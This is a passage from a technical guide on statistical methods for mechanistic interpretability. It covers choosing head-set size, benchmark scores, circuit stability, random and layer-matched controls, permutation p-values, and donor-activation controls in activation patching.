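4. Measure recovery once on each test task.

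A value of $k$ chosen on the discovery task may be too large for other tasks, because the extra heads may respond to details of wording that those tasks lack. It may also be too small if other tasks depend on heads that make little difference to the discovery task. Choosing the best $k$ separately for each test task would avoid both problems, but it would turn the test tasks into validation tasks.

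The uncertainty should reflect the number of tasks as well as the number of prompts. Suppose eight heads recover 90%, 85%, 77% and 60% on four validation tasks. The average is 78%, with a standard error of 6.6 points across tasks. More prompts would make each figure more precise but would do little to reduce the uncertainty about a fifth task.

### Rules for stopping

The following validation curve is an invented example. The bottom row divides each increase in recovery by the number of heads added.

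| Heads patched | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 22% | 41% | 63% | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| Gain per added head (points) | 22 | 19 | 11 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A common rule is to keep the smallest set of heads that reaches a fixed recovery threshold, often 80%. Here an 80% threshold gives 16 heads and a 75% threshold gives 8. Neither threshold has a theoretical basis, yet choosing the higher one doubles the size of the set. Part of the jump occurs because no sizes between 8 and 16 were tested. If recovery rises evenly over that range, a set of 10 would already pass 80%, so the researcher should test the sizes in between before reporting 16.

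Another approach is to stop at the bend in the curve, where additional heads begin to contribute much less. One way to find the bend is to draw a straight line from the first point to the last and choose the size at which the curve is highest above it. The curve is 43 points above the line at 8 heads, compared with 35 at 4 heads and 31 at 16, so the researcher would choose 8. But this choice depends on the largest number of heads tested. If the researcher also tests 128 heads and finds a recovery of 87%, the line becomes flatter and the bend moves to 16 heads, even though the results for up to 32 heads haven't changed.

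The one-standard-error rule, a convention from statistics, selects the smallest set whose score is within one standard error of the best. The best score in the example is 86%, so if every recovery has a standard error of 3 points, the cut-off is 83% and the rule selects 16 heads. The number of heads selected also depends on the amount of data. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error to 1.5 points and raise the cut-off to 84.5%, and the rule would select 32 heads.

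The standard error also matters for the threshold rule, because the 79% recovery at 8 heads is only a third of a standard error below 80%. If 79% is the true value, a new validation sample would put it at or above 80% about 37% of the time. A stricter researcher might require 95% confidence that true recovery exceeds the threshold, so the measured value would have to exceed it by about 4.9 points. The 75% threshold would then require 16 heads, and the 80% threshold would require 32.

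| Rule | Heads selected |
|---|---|
| Recovery of at least 75% | 8 |
| Recovery of at least 80% | 16 |
| Bend in the curve up to 32 heads | 8 |
| Within one standard error of the best | 16 |
| 95% confidence of at least 75% | 16 |
| 95% confidence of at least 80% | 32 |

The difference in recovery between two sizes can be estimated much more precisely than either recovery alone, because both come from the same prompts. If the scores at 8 and 16 heads have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, the difference of 5 points has a standard error of 1.3. The researcher can then be confident that 16 heads recover more than 8 but unsure whether 8 heads reach 80%. Resampling the prompts and recomputing the whole curve each time gives standard errors for both the individual recoveries and the differences between them.

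These rules serve different purposes, and none is clearly best. The main safeguard is to choose the rule before looking at the curve and to publish the whole curve, so that readers can apply a different rule. The rule should also specify how to handle recoveries above 100%, such as those in *In-Context Fixation*. If the rule is to pick the highest score, this overshoot counts as an improvement.

### Averaging over many sizes

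A researcher who wants to compare two ranking methods can avoid choosing $k$ by averaging over many sizes. MIB does this with faithfulness under resample ablation. If $f(p)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a proportion $p$ of the model, the benchmark's two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(p)\,dp, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(p)|\,dp$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. The benchmark approximates both from circuits that keep 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's edges. It counts a head as all the edges that leave it.

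CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task strongly, even if they outperform the full model. CMD increases with any difference from the full model, so it is better suited to explaining what the model does. The definitions imply that CMD is at least $|1 - \text{CPR}|$, so a very high CPR guarantees a poor CMD for the same circuits. In the shared task's results for IOI in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. The same circuits could not have both, so the two figures must come from different ways of selecting edges.

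Arad and colleagues found no clear winner among the methods in the 2025 competition. A combination of four scoring methods had the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small (2.43). One of the strongest entries on CMD used resampling to remove edges whose scores changed sign between samples.

Two methods from autumn 2026 show how much the choice of measure matters. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns one score for each component. Each training step draws a random circuit size, gives the highest-scoring components most of the weight, and adjusts the scores to increase the circuit's logit difference. In September the method led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The leading score means that the circuits' normalised logit difference, averaged over sizes, was more than five times the full model's.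 The circuits are therefore effective at producing the right answer but match the model's behaviour poorly.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduced JuntaLearner the following month. The method patches sampled sets of components, resamples sets with large joint effects more often, and shrinks the sets as training proceeds. On the public test data, its CMD averaged 0.24 over twelve model-task combinations, compared with 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution's released circuits. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot.

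Node-level attribution patching does badly on this benchmark. In the 2025 results, its CPR was between 0.26 and 0.38 on eight of eleven combinations. Arora and colleagues calculate that even a random ordering gets about 0.25, because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows to include the whole model. The low scores don't show that attribution patching ranks heads at random, because the benchmark ranks heads and MLPs together. Arora and colleagues found that poorly performing gradient methods differed from their own method on MLPs but not on heads.

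Both measures also give little weight to small circuits. Eight heads are 0.8% of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, so if the researcher ranked only heads, sets of up to 8 would contribute less than 1% of the area. Averaging on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100% of the heads would raise their weight to about 30%.

Both papers from autumn 2026 propose a logarithmic score. Arora and colleagues' compactness score averages the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer. The circuit recognition score from Vaidyanathan and colleagues averages faithfulness but counts anything above 1 as 1. They give an example in which the choice of score reverses the verdict on two rankings, from a grammar task in Qwen3-1.7B:

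| Score | Ranking that recovers the behaviour early | Ranking that recovers it late and overshoots |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

For a study of small head sets, the ranking that recovers the behaviour early is clearly more useful.

The same work tested sets of up to about 25 heads on held-out prompts, in three models and on five tasks. Replacing the heads' outputs with corrupted ones did more damage when heads were ranked by signed scores than by absolute scores. For exact single-head patching, the circuit recognition score for damage was 0.64 with signed scores and 0.56 with absolute scores. For edge attribution patching, it was 0.56 with signed scores and 0.39 with absolute scores. This is probably because ranking by absolute scores also selects heads that oppose the right answer, and corrupting those heads offsets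 some of the damage. Signed scores are therefore usually the better ranking for choosing a set of heads meant to carry the behaviour.

An average over sizes evaluates a whole ranking, so a study that reports a particular head set still needs a rule for choosing $k$.

### How much the selected circuit varies

A precise recovery score does not mean that the choice of heads is stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients. They drew 100 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, and repeated the whole search on every sample. They then compared each pair of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

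$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average index was 0.56 across models and tasks. If two circuits are the same size, this means that they share about 72% of their edges. The results differed greatly between models:

| Model | Indirect objects (IOI) | Subject–verb agreement | Later year (greater-than) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
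| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Individual scores vary widely between prompts. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its average, while for the gradient estimate it was often larger than the average. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces this error to roughly a tenth, so edges with large effects should be easy to find. Edges with similar scores near the cut-off can still swap ranks between samples.

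Some of the instability comes from circuits that do not reproduce the model's behaviour well, and it is not very surprising that a search finds different circuits when none of them works. In the two Llama models, the bootstrap circuits for IOI gave a different answer from the full model on 66% and 69% of prompts, compared with 11% in GPT-2 small.

The size of the circuit also depends on the analysis settings. When Méloux and colleagues changed the gradient method, the way of averaging scores or the type of ablation, the IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct ranged from 3 to 12 edges, and the greater-than circuit from 10 to 33. A researcher should therefore fix these settings before choosing $k$.

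By contrast, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits from EAP-IG and two related methods as highly stable when the data change. The toolkit stores scores for whole components or neurons. This may explain part of the disagreement, because two circuits can use the same head through different edges.

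*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested a related gradient method, CEAP, in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. Overall, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG and similarly faithful. The paper also found that different prompt templates activate different circuits. Researchers who mix templates should therefore use the same mixture in their discovery and validation data, or search each template separately.

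Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This is a strict standard for small head sets. Two sets of 8 heads that differ by one head have an index of 7/9, or 0.78, so the average can exceed 0.8 only if many samples give identical sets.

The share of samples that select each head is more informative for small sets. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task by varying several settings at once. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 7 in more than 80% of them. A similar count for heads would separate heads that are selected consistently from those just above the cut-off. If the sets change but their recovery on test data does not, the heads near the cut-off may be interchangeable.

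### When validation faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use validation scores to choose between circuits of the same size, such as those from different ranking methods. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness makes this choice correctly. Their main results concern four tasks with circuits from earlier studies: IOI, greater-than, completing Python documentation and predicting acronyms. The experiment had four steps:

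1. Run four discovery methods with 30 random seeds each, using 100 discovery prompts per seed, and trim every circuit to the size of the known one.
2. Score each circuit's faithfulness on 100 validation prompts. The score was the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.
3. On 100 separate test prompts, measure how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. For greater-than, count instead how often it gives a valid later year.
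4. For every pair of circuits from the same task and method, check whether the one with the better validation score has the worse test result.

In steps 2 and 3, Geng and colleagues replaced signals outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, using three donors for each prompt. They also repeated the validation step with mean and zero ablation, but left the test unchanged. The table shows how often choosing by faithfulness selected the circuit with the worse test result. For validation with resampling, the last column gives the average loss in those cases.

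| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average loss under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Under resampling, the more faithful circuit was therefore the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but the average loss was at most 2 points. With 100 test prompts, a 95% rate of agreement with the model has a standard error of about 2 points. Comparing circuits on the same prompts reduces the error in the difference between them, but some of these reversals are probably still due to noise.

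Across all three types of ablation, the worse circuit had the better KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. The loss was at least 5 points in 144 of these, or 0.9% of all comparisons. A circuit that does better on all three metrics can therefore still be the worse choice, but a large loss is unlikely.

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the signals that a circuit receives from the rest of the model. A circuit can therefore score well because these changes affect it little, even if another circuit reproduces the model's answers better.

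To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that differed by at least 0.5 points in test performance and in which the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness on both validation and test prompts. They then restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, made the better circuit score better on faithfulness on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

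This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the surrounding signals, but weaker evidence that restoring them makes faithfulness more accurate in general. The search started only from cases where the original ranking was wrong, and it tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, which gives a close ranking many chances to reverse.

The test also limits the whole experiment because it measures behaviour under resampling. It too replaces the signals around the circuit, so it does not independently measure the true mechanism. Some of the higher error rates for mean and zero ablation may simply reflect the difference between the validation and test procedures. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the mechanism that produces them.

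Most of the circuits are also sets of edges. Only the acronym task uses whole heads, and its known circuit has 8. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped some of these heads for others and compared the resulting sets. The worse set scored better on faithfulness in 7.8% of pairs under resampling, 20.2% under mean ablation and 33.8% under zero ablation. The average losses in those cases were 4, 16 and 25 points, respectively.

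For head sets, the type of ablation matters more than a small difference in validation score. A researcher should use the same type for validation and testing, and check how often each candidate set gives the model's own answer. If the scores of two sets differ by less than their paired standard error, the validation data do not justify calling one set better.

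## Comparing the chosen heads with random and layer-matched heads

If eight heads recover 79% of a behaviour on test prompts, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much eight other heads would recover. Researchers therefore repeat the joint patch with control heads, keeping the prompts, token positions and metric the same. How they choose the control heads determines which alternative explanation they can rule out.

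| Control heads | Explanation the control tests |
|---|---|
| Random heads, same number | Any eight heads would do |
| Random heads, same number in each layer | Any eight heads at this depth would do |
| Random heads with a similar output size or activation change | Any equally large change would do |

The comparison needs prompts that were not used to rank the heads. In the earlier example of 1,024 heads with no average effect, the top eight seemed to recover 22% on the discovery prompts by chance. Random sets of eight would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the selected set would score higher than all of them despite having no real effect.

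Random heads from the whole model are the easiest control to beat. Most heads have little effect on most tasks, so these sets usually recover almost nothing. Layer matching is a stricter control because it accounts for where the chosen heads sit in the model. If the answer is already in the residual stream by layer 9, many later heads may carry some of it, and a head could do well just because it comes after that layer.

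Matching on size matters because of how attribution patching ranks heads. The score is a dot product, so it equals

$$\hat{\Delta} = \|\delta\| \, \|g\| \cos\theta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the head's output between the two runs, $g$ is the gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The ranking therefore favours heads whose outputs change a lot. A random head may recover nothing simply because its output is nearly the same in both runs, so that patching it changes very little.

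To control for this, the researcher measures the average length of $\delta$ for every head, sorts the heads into groups by length, and replaces each selected head with a random one from the same group. The length should be measured after multiplying by $W_O$, where the output enters the residual stream. For zero ablation, the researcher should instead match the length of the whole output, because zero ablation removes all of it. Sometimes this control is impossible because no other heads change as much as the selected ones. A complementary control keeps the selected heads and scrambles the donor.

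### Drawing the sets and calculating a p-value

The procedure is the same for all three controls:

1. Fix the selected heads, the test prompts and the metric.
2. Draw a random set of the same size that meets the matching conditions, giving every eligible set the same chance.
3. Patch it on the test prompts and record its recovery.
4. Repeat until there are $m$ random sets, and count the number $b$ that do at least as well as the selected set.

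The permutation p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}$$

The added ones count the selected set among the draws. Even if it beats every random set, the p-value cannot fall below $1/(m+1)$.

| Random sets drawn | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.032 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

Three random sets therefore cannot give a statistically significant result, however poorly they perform. Omitting the ones from $(b+1)/(m+1)$ gives $b/m$, which can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (*Permutation p-values should never be zero*, 2016) found that many software packages make this mistake, and that most published permutation p-values are too low by about $1/m$.

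Testing thirty random sets leaves considerable uncertainty. If none of them matches the selected set, up to 9.5% of all possible random sets could still match it, at 95% confidence. With 999 sets, this limit falls to 0.3%.

A set of heads can have a small p-value because it is unusual compared with random sets, even if it recovers little. If random heads recover nothing, a set that recovers 5% can have a p-value of 0.001, so reports should always give the recovery beside the p-value.

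Researchers should also plot every random set's recovery, because an average can hide the effect of a single head. Suppose 1,000 random sets of eight heads recover 3% on average, compared with 79% for the selected set. That average could come from 960 sets that recover about 1% and 40 that recover about 50% because they all contain the same head. In a model with about 200 heads, any given head would appear in roughly 40 of the 1,000 sets. The plot would show that one head supplies most of the recovery.

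### When a layer has too few heads

Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers of 8 heads, 208 in total. There are about 76 trillion ways to choose eight of them, but far fewer if they must come from the same layers as the chosen heads. If two of the chosen heads are in one layer, the other six heads in that layer form only 15 alternative pairs.

| Heads selected in one layer | Alternative sets that avoid them |
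|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 0 |

When the selected heads are spread over several layers, the numbers of alternatives in each layer multiply. One head in each of eight layers gives 7⁸, or 5.8 million, alternative sets. Having too few alternatives is a serious problem when the whole set lies in one or two layers. For two heads in the same layer, even if the selected pair outperforms all 15 alternative pairs, the p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

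Drawing 999 sets from these 15 pairs would only repeat the same pairs, and the resulting p-value of 0.001 would be wrong. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula above is exact when the draws are distinct and exclude the observed arrangement. With so few pairs, the researcher can test them all.

Excluding the selected heads from the controls, a common practice, can also make p-values too small. Suppose one of the layer's eight heads produces the whole effect and a researcher picks a pair at random. Of the 28 possible pairs, 7 contain that head, so the researcher has a 25% chance of picking it. The chosen pair would then have a larger effect than all 15 pairs that contain neither of its heads, giving a p-value of 0.0625. A valid test would give a random choice a p-value this low at most 6.25% of the time.

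Allowing the controls to share a head with the selected pair solves this. The selected pair is then compared with all 27 other pairs, of which 6 contain the working head and do equally well, so the p-value is 7/28, or 0.25. The smallest possible p-value also falls to 1/28, or 0.036. Controls that avoid the selected heads still show what the other heads can do, but the p-value should come from control sets that may include selected heads.

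Another option is to match heads by groups of neighbouring layers. Three layers of Gemma 2-2B contain 24 heads and 276 possible pairs, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.004, but this controls for depth less tightly.

### Noisy controls in the earliest layers

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, June 2026) applied layer matching to four tasks in three models, each with about a billion active parameters. Xu selected heads by where they attend, not by attribution patching, and ablated them by replacing their outputs with averages. For each comparison, Xu drew ten random sets of the same size from the same layers, excluding the selected heads. The table shows how much each ablation changed accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the comparisons. In the "next in sequence" task, the model continues lists such as the days of the week.

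| Model and task | Selected heads | Random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, greater-than | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B, IOI | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| OLMo 1B, IOI | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 |
| Pythia 1B, next in sequence | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B, next in sequence | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |

The greater-than result in Pythia is very clear, because the five selected heads come from layers 4 to 11 and removing other heads from those layers has no effect. On the sequence task in OLMo, all five selected heads are in layer 0, where the model first processes the tokens, and removing almost any five heads from that layer does great damage. Xu concludes that random heads from the same layer are not a tight control when the selected heads are concentrated in the earliest layers.

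Even in this case, the control shows that most of the 81-point drop is not specific to the selected heads. Mean ablation probably makes the problem worse, because it erases much of what layer 0 has computed about each token. Patching between two prompts that differ by one word changes much less, so random early heads should have smaller effects under that intervention.

Xu's results also show why one random set is not enough. On the sequence task in Pythia, the first random set lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, which made the selected heads look 11 times as important. The ten later sets lowered it by 21 points on average, with effects ranging from a 73-point drop to a 1-point gain. At least one random set therefore lowered accuracy more than the selected heads did, so the p-value cannot be below 2/11, or 0.18.

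Xu summarises many comparisons as the ratio of the selected heads' effect to the random average. This ratio is unstable when the random average is close to zero. For IOI in OLMoE, the ratio is 34, but the 18-point drop is only about 3.4 standard deviations from the random average.

### Two random-head comparisons from autumn 2026

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) fixed their choice of heads before the main experiments. They studied hybrid models, in which recurrent layers replace most of the attention layers. The task requires two-step reasoning, such as working out that a ball is in the garden from "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden".

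The researchers copied the model's state at the final token from one story into another. If the copied state carries the name "Alice", the model's answer should shift towards the place where the second story puts Alice. They then tested whether eight of the 32 heads in one attention layer could produce this shift by giving only those heads the outputs they had after the copy. They ranked the heads on 30 discovery examples and measured the effect on 200 new ones. The table gives the increase in the predicted answer's logit relative to two other candidates.

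| Intervention | Nemotron-H | Granite-H | Nemotron-3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole state | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Eight selected heads only | 1.18 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Other 24 heads only | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Eight lowest-ranked heads only | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.14 |

The selected heads beat every random set of eight in all three models. All the heads come from one layer, so the random sets were automatically layer-matched. Granite-H had 255 random sets and Nano had 63, which gives p-values of 1/256 (0.004) and 1/64 (0.016). Both are the lowest values possible with that many sets, so they differ because of the number of sets, not the strength of the effect. The selected heads reproduced more of the effect in Nano (93%) than in Granite-H (75%), despite Nano's higher p-value.

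The selected heads can outperform every random set without being the whole mechanism. In Granite-H, the other 24 heads alone produced more than a third of the full effect. The eight lowest-ranked heads are easier to beat than random heads because they ranked last for their poor results.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that instruct Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie. In an honest run, they replaced the outputs of between 1 and 30 of the top-ranked heads with those heads' average outputs from lying runs. A few of these heads produced most of the change in behaviour, while equal numbers of random heads had almost no effect.

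Yang and colleagues describe matching the random heads to the chosen heads in number but not in layer. The heads with the largest effects are concentrated in layers 13 to 15, which contain 96 of the model's 1,024 heads. A random set of eight has about a 45% chance of including none of these. The comparison therefore rules out the possibility that any eight heads would work, but it is weaker evidence that other heads from the same layers would not. The single-head patches add a little evidence on this point, since only a few middle-layer heads had a large effect on their own.

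### Formal tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns such comparisons into five statistical tests. Its circuits are sets of connections, but most of the ideas also apply to sets of heads.

| Test | Measurement | Result expected of a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | How often the circuit scores higher than the full model on a prompt | About half the time |
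| Independence | Whether the model's scores without the circuit are related to its original scores | No relationship |
| Minimality | The effect of removing each connection, compared with removing one from a randomly added path | Every connection matters more than a random addition |
| Sufficiency | The circuit's faithfulness, compared with that of random circuits | More faithful than at least 90% of them |
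| Partial necessity | The damage from removing the circuit, compared with removing random circuits | More damage than at least 90% of them |

The last two tests check whether the circuit would beat more than 90% of all possible random circuits. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison, so a circuit had to beat at least 96 of them to pass at the 5% level, the same number needed for a permutation p-value of 0.05 or less. With many more draws, the permutation test is stricter, because it requires the circuit to beat about 95% of the random circuits, while these tests require only slightly more than 90%.

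By contrast, a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless there is enough evidence against it in the data, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

They applied the tests to six circuits. The two that came from compiled programs, whose correct circuits are known, behaved largely as expected. Among the four that researchers had found in trained models, none passed all of the first three tests:

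- The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed independence and minimality.
- The circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality.
- The IOI and greater-than circuits passed none of the three.

Both circuits that passed a test came from very small models. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

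The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. A random circuit that large will usually still lack at least a few of the connections the task needs, so this result is less surprising than it sounds.

In the test of partial necessity, removing the published circuit did more damage on all four tasks than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. This was not always true when the random circuits could include the published circuit's connections. As with pairs of heads in Gemma 2-2B, excluding overlap makes the test easier to pass.

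On IOI and greater-than, replacing every connection with its corrupted value did less damage than replacing only the circuit's connections. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern for IOI heads. The pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation, and they conclude that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly when the replacement values come from corrupted prompts.

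### Repeating the search on a model with random weights

All these controls compare parts of the same trained model, so they cannot show whether the search would find apparently important heads in any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a control for the whole procedure. The researcher keeps the architecture, replaces the trained weights with random ones, and repeats every step, from ranking the heads to the final measurement.

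The two prompts in an IOI pair end with the same token, so any difference between the runs at the final position must come through attention heads. Patching all the heads therefore recovers 100% of the gap, whether or not the model has learned anything.

A few heads may also be enough to recover the gap in a random model. Suppose each of the 144 heads in a random copy of GPT-2 small contributes an independent random amount to the gap on one prompt pair, with a standard deviation of 1. The total gap then has a standard deviation of 12, while the eight most helpful heads contribute about 16. On that pair, those eight would recover more than a typical gap, and far more than random heads from the same model.

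This apparent success should mostly disappear on new names, so the random model needs the same separation between discovery and test prompts as the trained one. The researcher should also report the size of the gap between the model's outputs on the two prompts, since recovering 80% of a very small gap means little. The p-value formula is the same, with random models in place of random head sets. The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random models and 0.0099 with 100.

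*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did better than guessing at predicting whether film reviews were positive, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. These results show how much the choice of baseline matters, but not how often a search for attention heads would fail the same test.

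Beating a fully random model is still a weak test, because such a model cannot perform the task. Stricter tests randomise only one block of layers or use a partly trained model.

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, if a researcher tests all 208 attention heads of Gemma 2-2B separately at the 5% level, about 10 will pass by chance.

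The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Shi and colleagues use it when testing many connections for minimality. For 208 heads, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00024, and a permutation test needs at least 4,159 random draws to reach it. A single test of one head set, fixed in advance, needs no correction. But if the researcher tests the set on two tasks and would count success on either, the threshold for each is 0.025, which a test with 30 random sets cannot reach.

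## Testing what the donor activations carry

Even when a set of heads restores a behaviour better than every random set patched from the same donor, the patch may have erased the wrong answer without supplying the right one. Or it may have copied an answer that other parts of the model had already computed in the donor run. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers patch the same heads with activations from different donors.

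### How erasing information can recover half the gap

A patch that only makes the logits of "Mary" and "John" equal scores a recovery of 50%. Nanda attributes this to the mirrored IOI prompts. The logit difference runs from $-x$ to $x$, so erasing the signal moves it halfway, to zero. Erasing half of the signal gives a recovery of 25%. On mirrored prompts, any recovery up to 50% could therefore come from erasure alone.

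Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. This exposes a patch that damages the whole model, because the right answer's logit does not rise. They also list probability as a metric that avoids this false positive. But neither check catches a patch that erases only the information about which name to choose. The model still predicts a name but splits its probability between "John" and "Mary". This might raise the probability of "Mary" from 3% to nearly 50%, and would raise its logit too.

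One solution is to use a recipient prompt that doesn't favour either answer. Nanda suggests a prompt with three different names, such as "John and Mary … Charlie". Its logit difference starts near zero, so erasing information would not increase it. Factual prompts also help. If an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" raises the logit of "Paris" after "The Colosseum is in", erasure is an unlikely explanation, because it would not favour Paris over other cities. Log probability is a less reliable measure here, because lowering the logit of "Rome" raises the log probability of every other city. Nanda therefore suggests comparing Paris with an uninvolved city such as Berlin.

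The three-name prompt can also be used as a neutral donor for a mirrored recipient. If the clean donor recovers 45% of the gap and the neutral donor recovers 40%, only 5 percentage points of the recovery depend on what the clean donor carried.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) builds the safeguard into its measure, which tracks the one wrong answer predicted by combining the donor's content with the recipient's prompt. The measure has an expected value of zero if a patch only destroys information. Patches in the deepest layers, from layer 51 onwards, failed this control. They moved the donor's nearly finished answer instead of the hidden variable the study was looking for.

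### Six donor controls

The table describes what each control should do if the heads carry the donor's rule, as opposed to its answer or its wording.

| Donor | Explanation it tests | Expected result if the heads carry the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Another item, paired at random | Any donor would do | A smaller effect, unless the items share the rule |
| Same rule as the original donor, different tokens | The effect depends on particular words | The same effect |
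| Same answer as the recipient, different computation | The patch moves an answer | The recipient applies the donor's rule to its own tokens |
| Same computation as the recipient, different wording | The patch moves general context | Little effect |
| The recipient itself | The patching code is faulty | No effect |
| A random vector of equal size | Any equally large disturbance would do | Little effect |

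The simplest control is *random pairing*, which takes the donor activations from a different item but still scores the original item's answers. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) used this control when patching the residual stream on prompts where a definition conflicts with a word's usual meaning. The study drew 50 random pairings for each model. In every model, the matched donor scored higher than all 50, which gives a permutation p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02.

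Small samples make this control hard to interpret. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), matched donors corrected 33.3% of 24 hallucinated answers and donors from random prompts corrected 12.5%. The difference had a p-value of 0.056, so it is unclear whether the donor's content mattered. Results can also depend on the particular pairing. *Gathered, Not Admitted* repeated its main tests with three pairings and reached the same conclusions about significance each time, but the layer with the largest effect varied.

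Patching in *the recipient's own activations* should change nothing. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026) requires the same choices after this patch and probabilities within 0.00001 of the originals. A researcher can also patch a head in the last layer at an earlier token position. No later component carries that output to the final position, so any effect on the next-token prediction means the code has an error.

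Random vectors control only for the size of the disturbance, so *Which Differences Matter?* adds a stricter control, a vector of the same size that points from one answer towards another. A patch that does no better than this control may simply be pushing the model towards an answer.

Donors can also differ from the recipient in one variable at a time. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) used such donors on a transformer whose task has three inputs, N, B and D. Patching the keys and values that later positions read from the D token moved the answer towards the donor's when the donor differed in D, but not when it differed in N or B. Because the effect depended on which input differed, a general disturbance would not explain it.

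### What "shuffled donor" can mean

Researchers use "shuffled" for several of these controls, and the same result can have opposite meanings depending on the control. If the shuffle pairs each recipient with an unrelated donor, a fall in recovery is the desired result, because it shows that the donor's content matters. If the shuffle replaces the donor's tokens but keeps its rule, a fall suggests that the heads carry something specific to those tokens, while continued recovery is evidence for an abstract rule.

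A random pairing can accidentally become the second kind of shuffle. If every prompt in a dataset follows the same rule, any donor carries that rule, so recovery may persist despite the random pairing.

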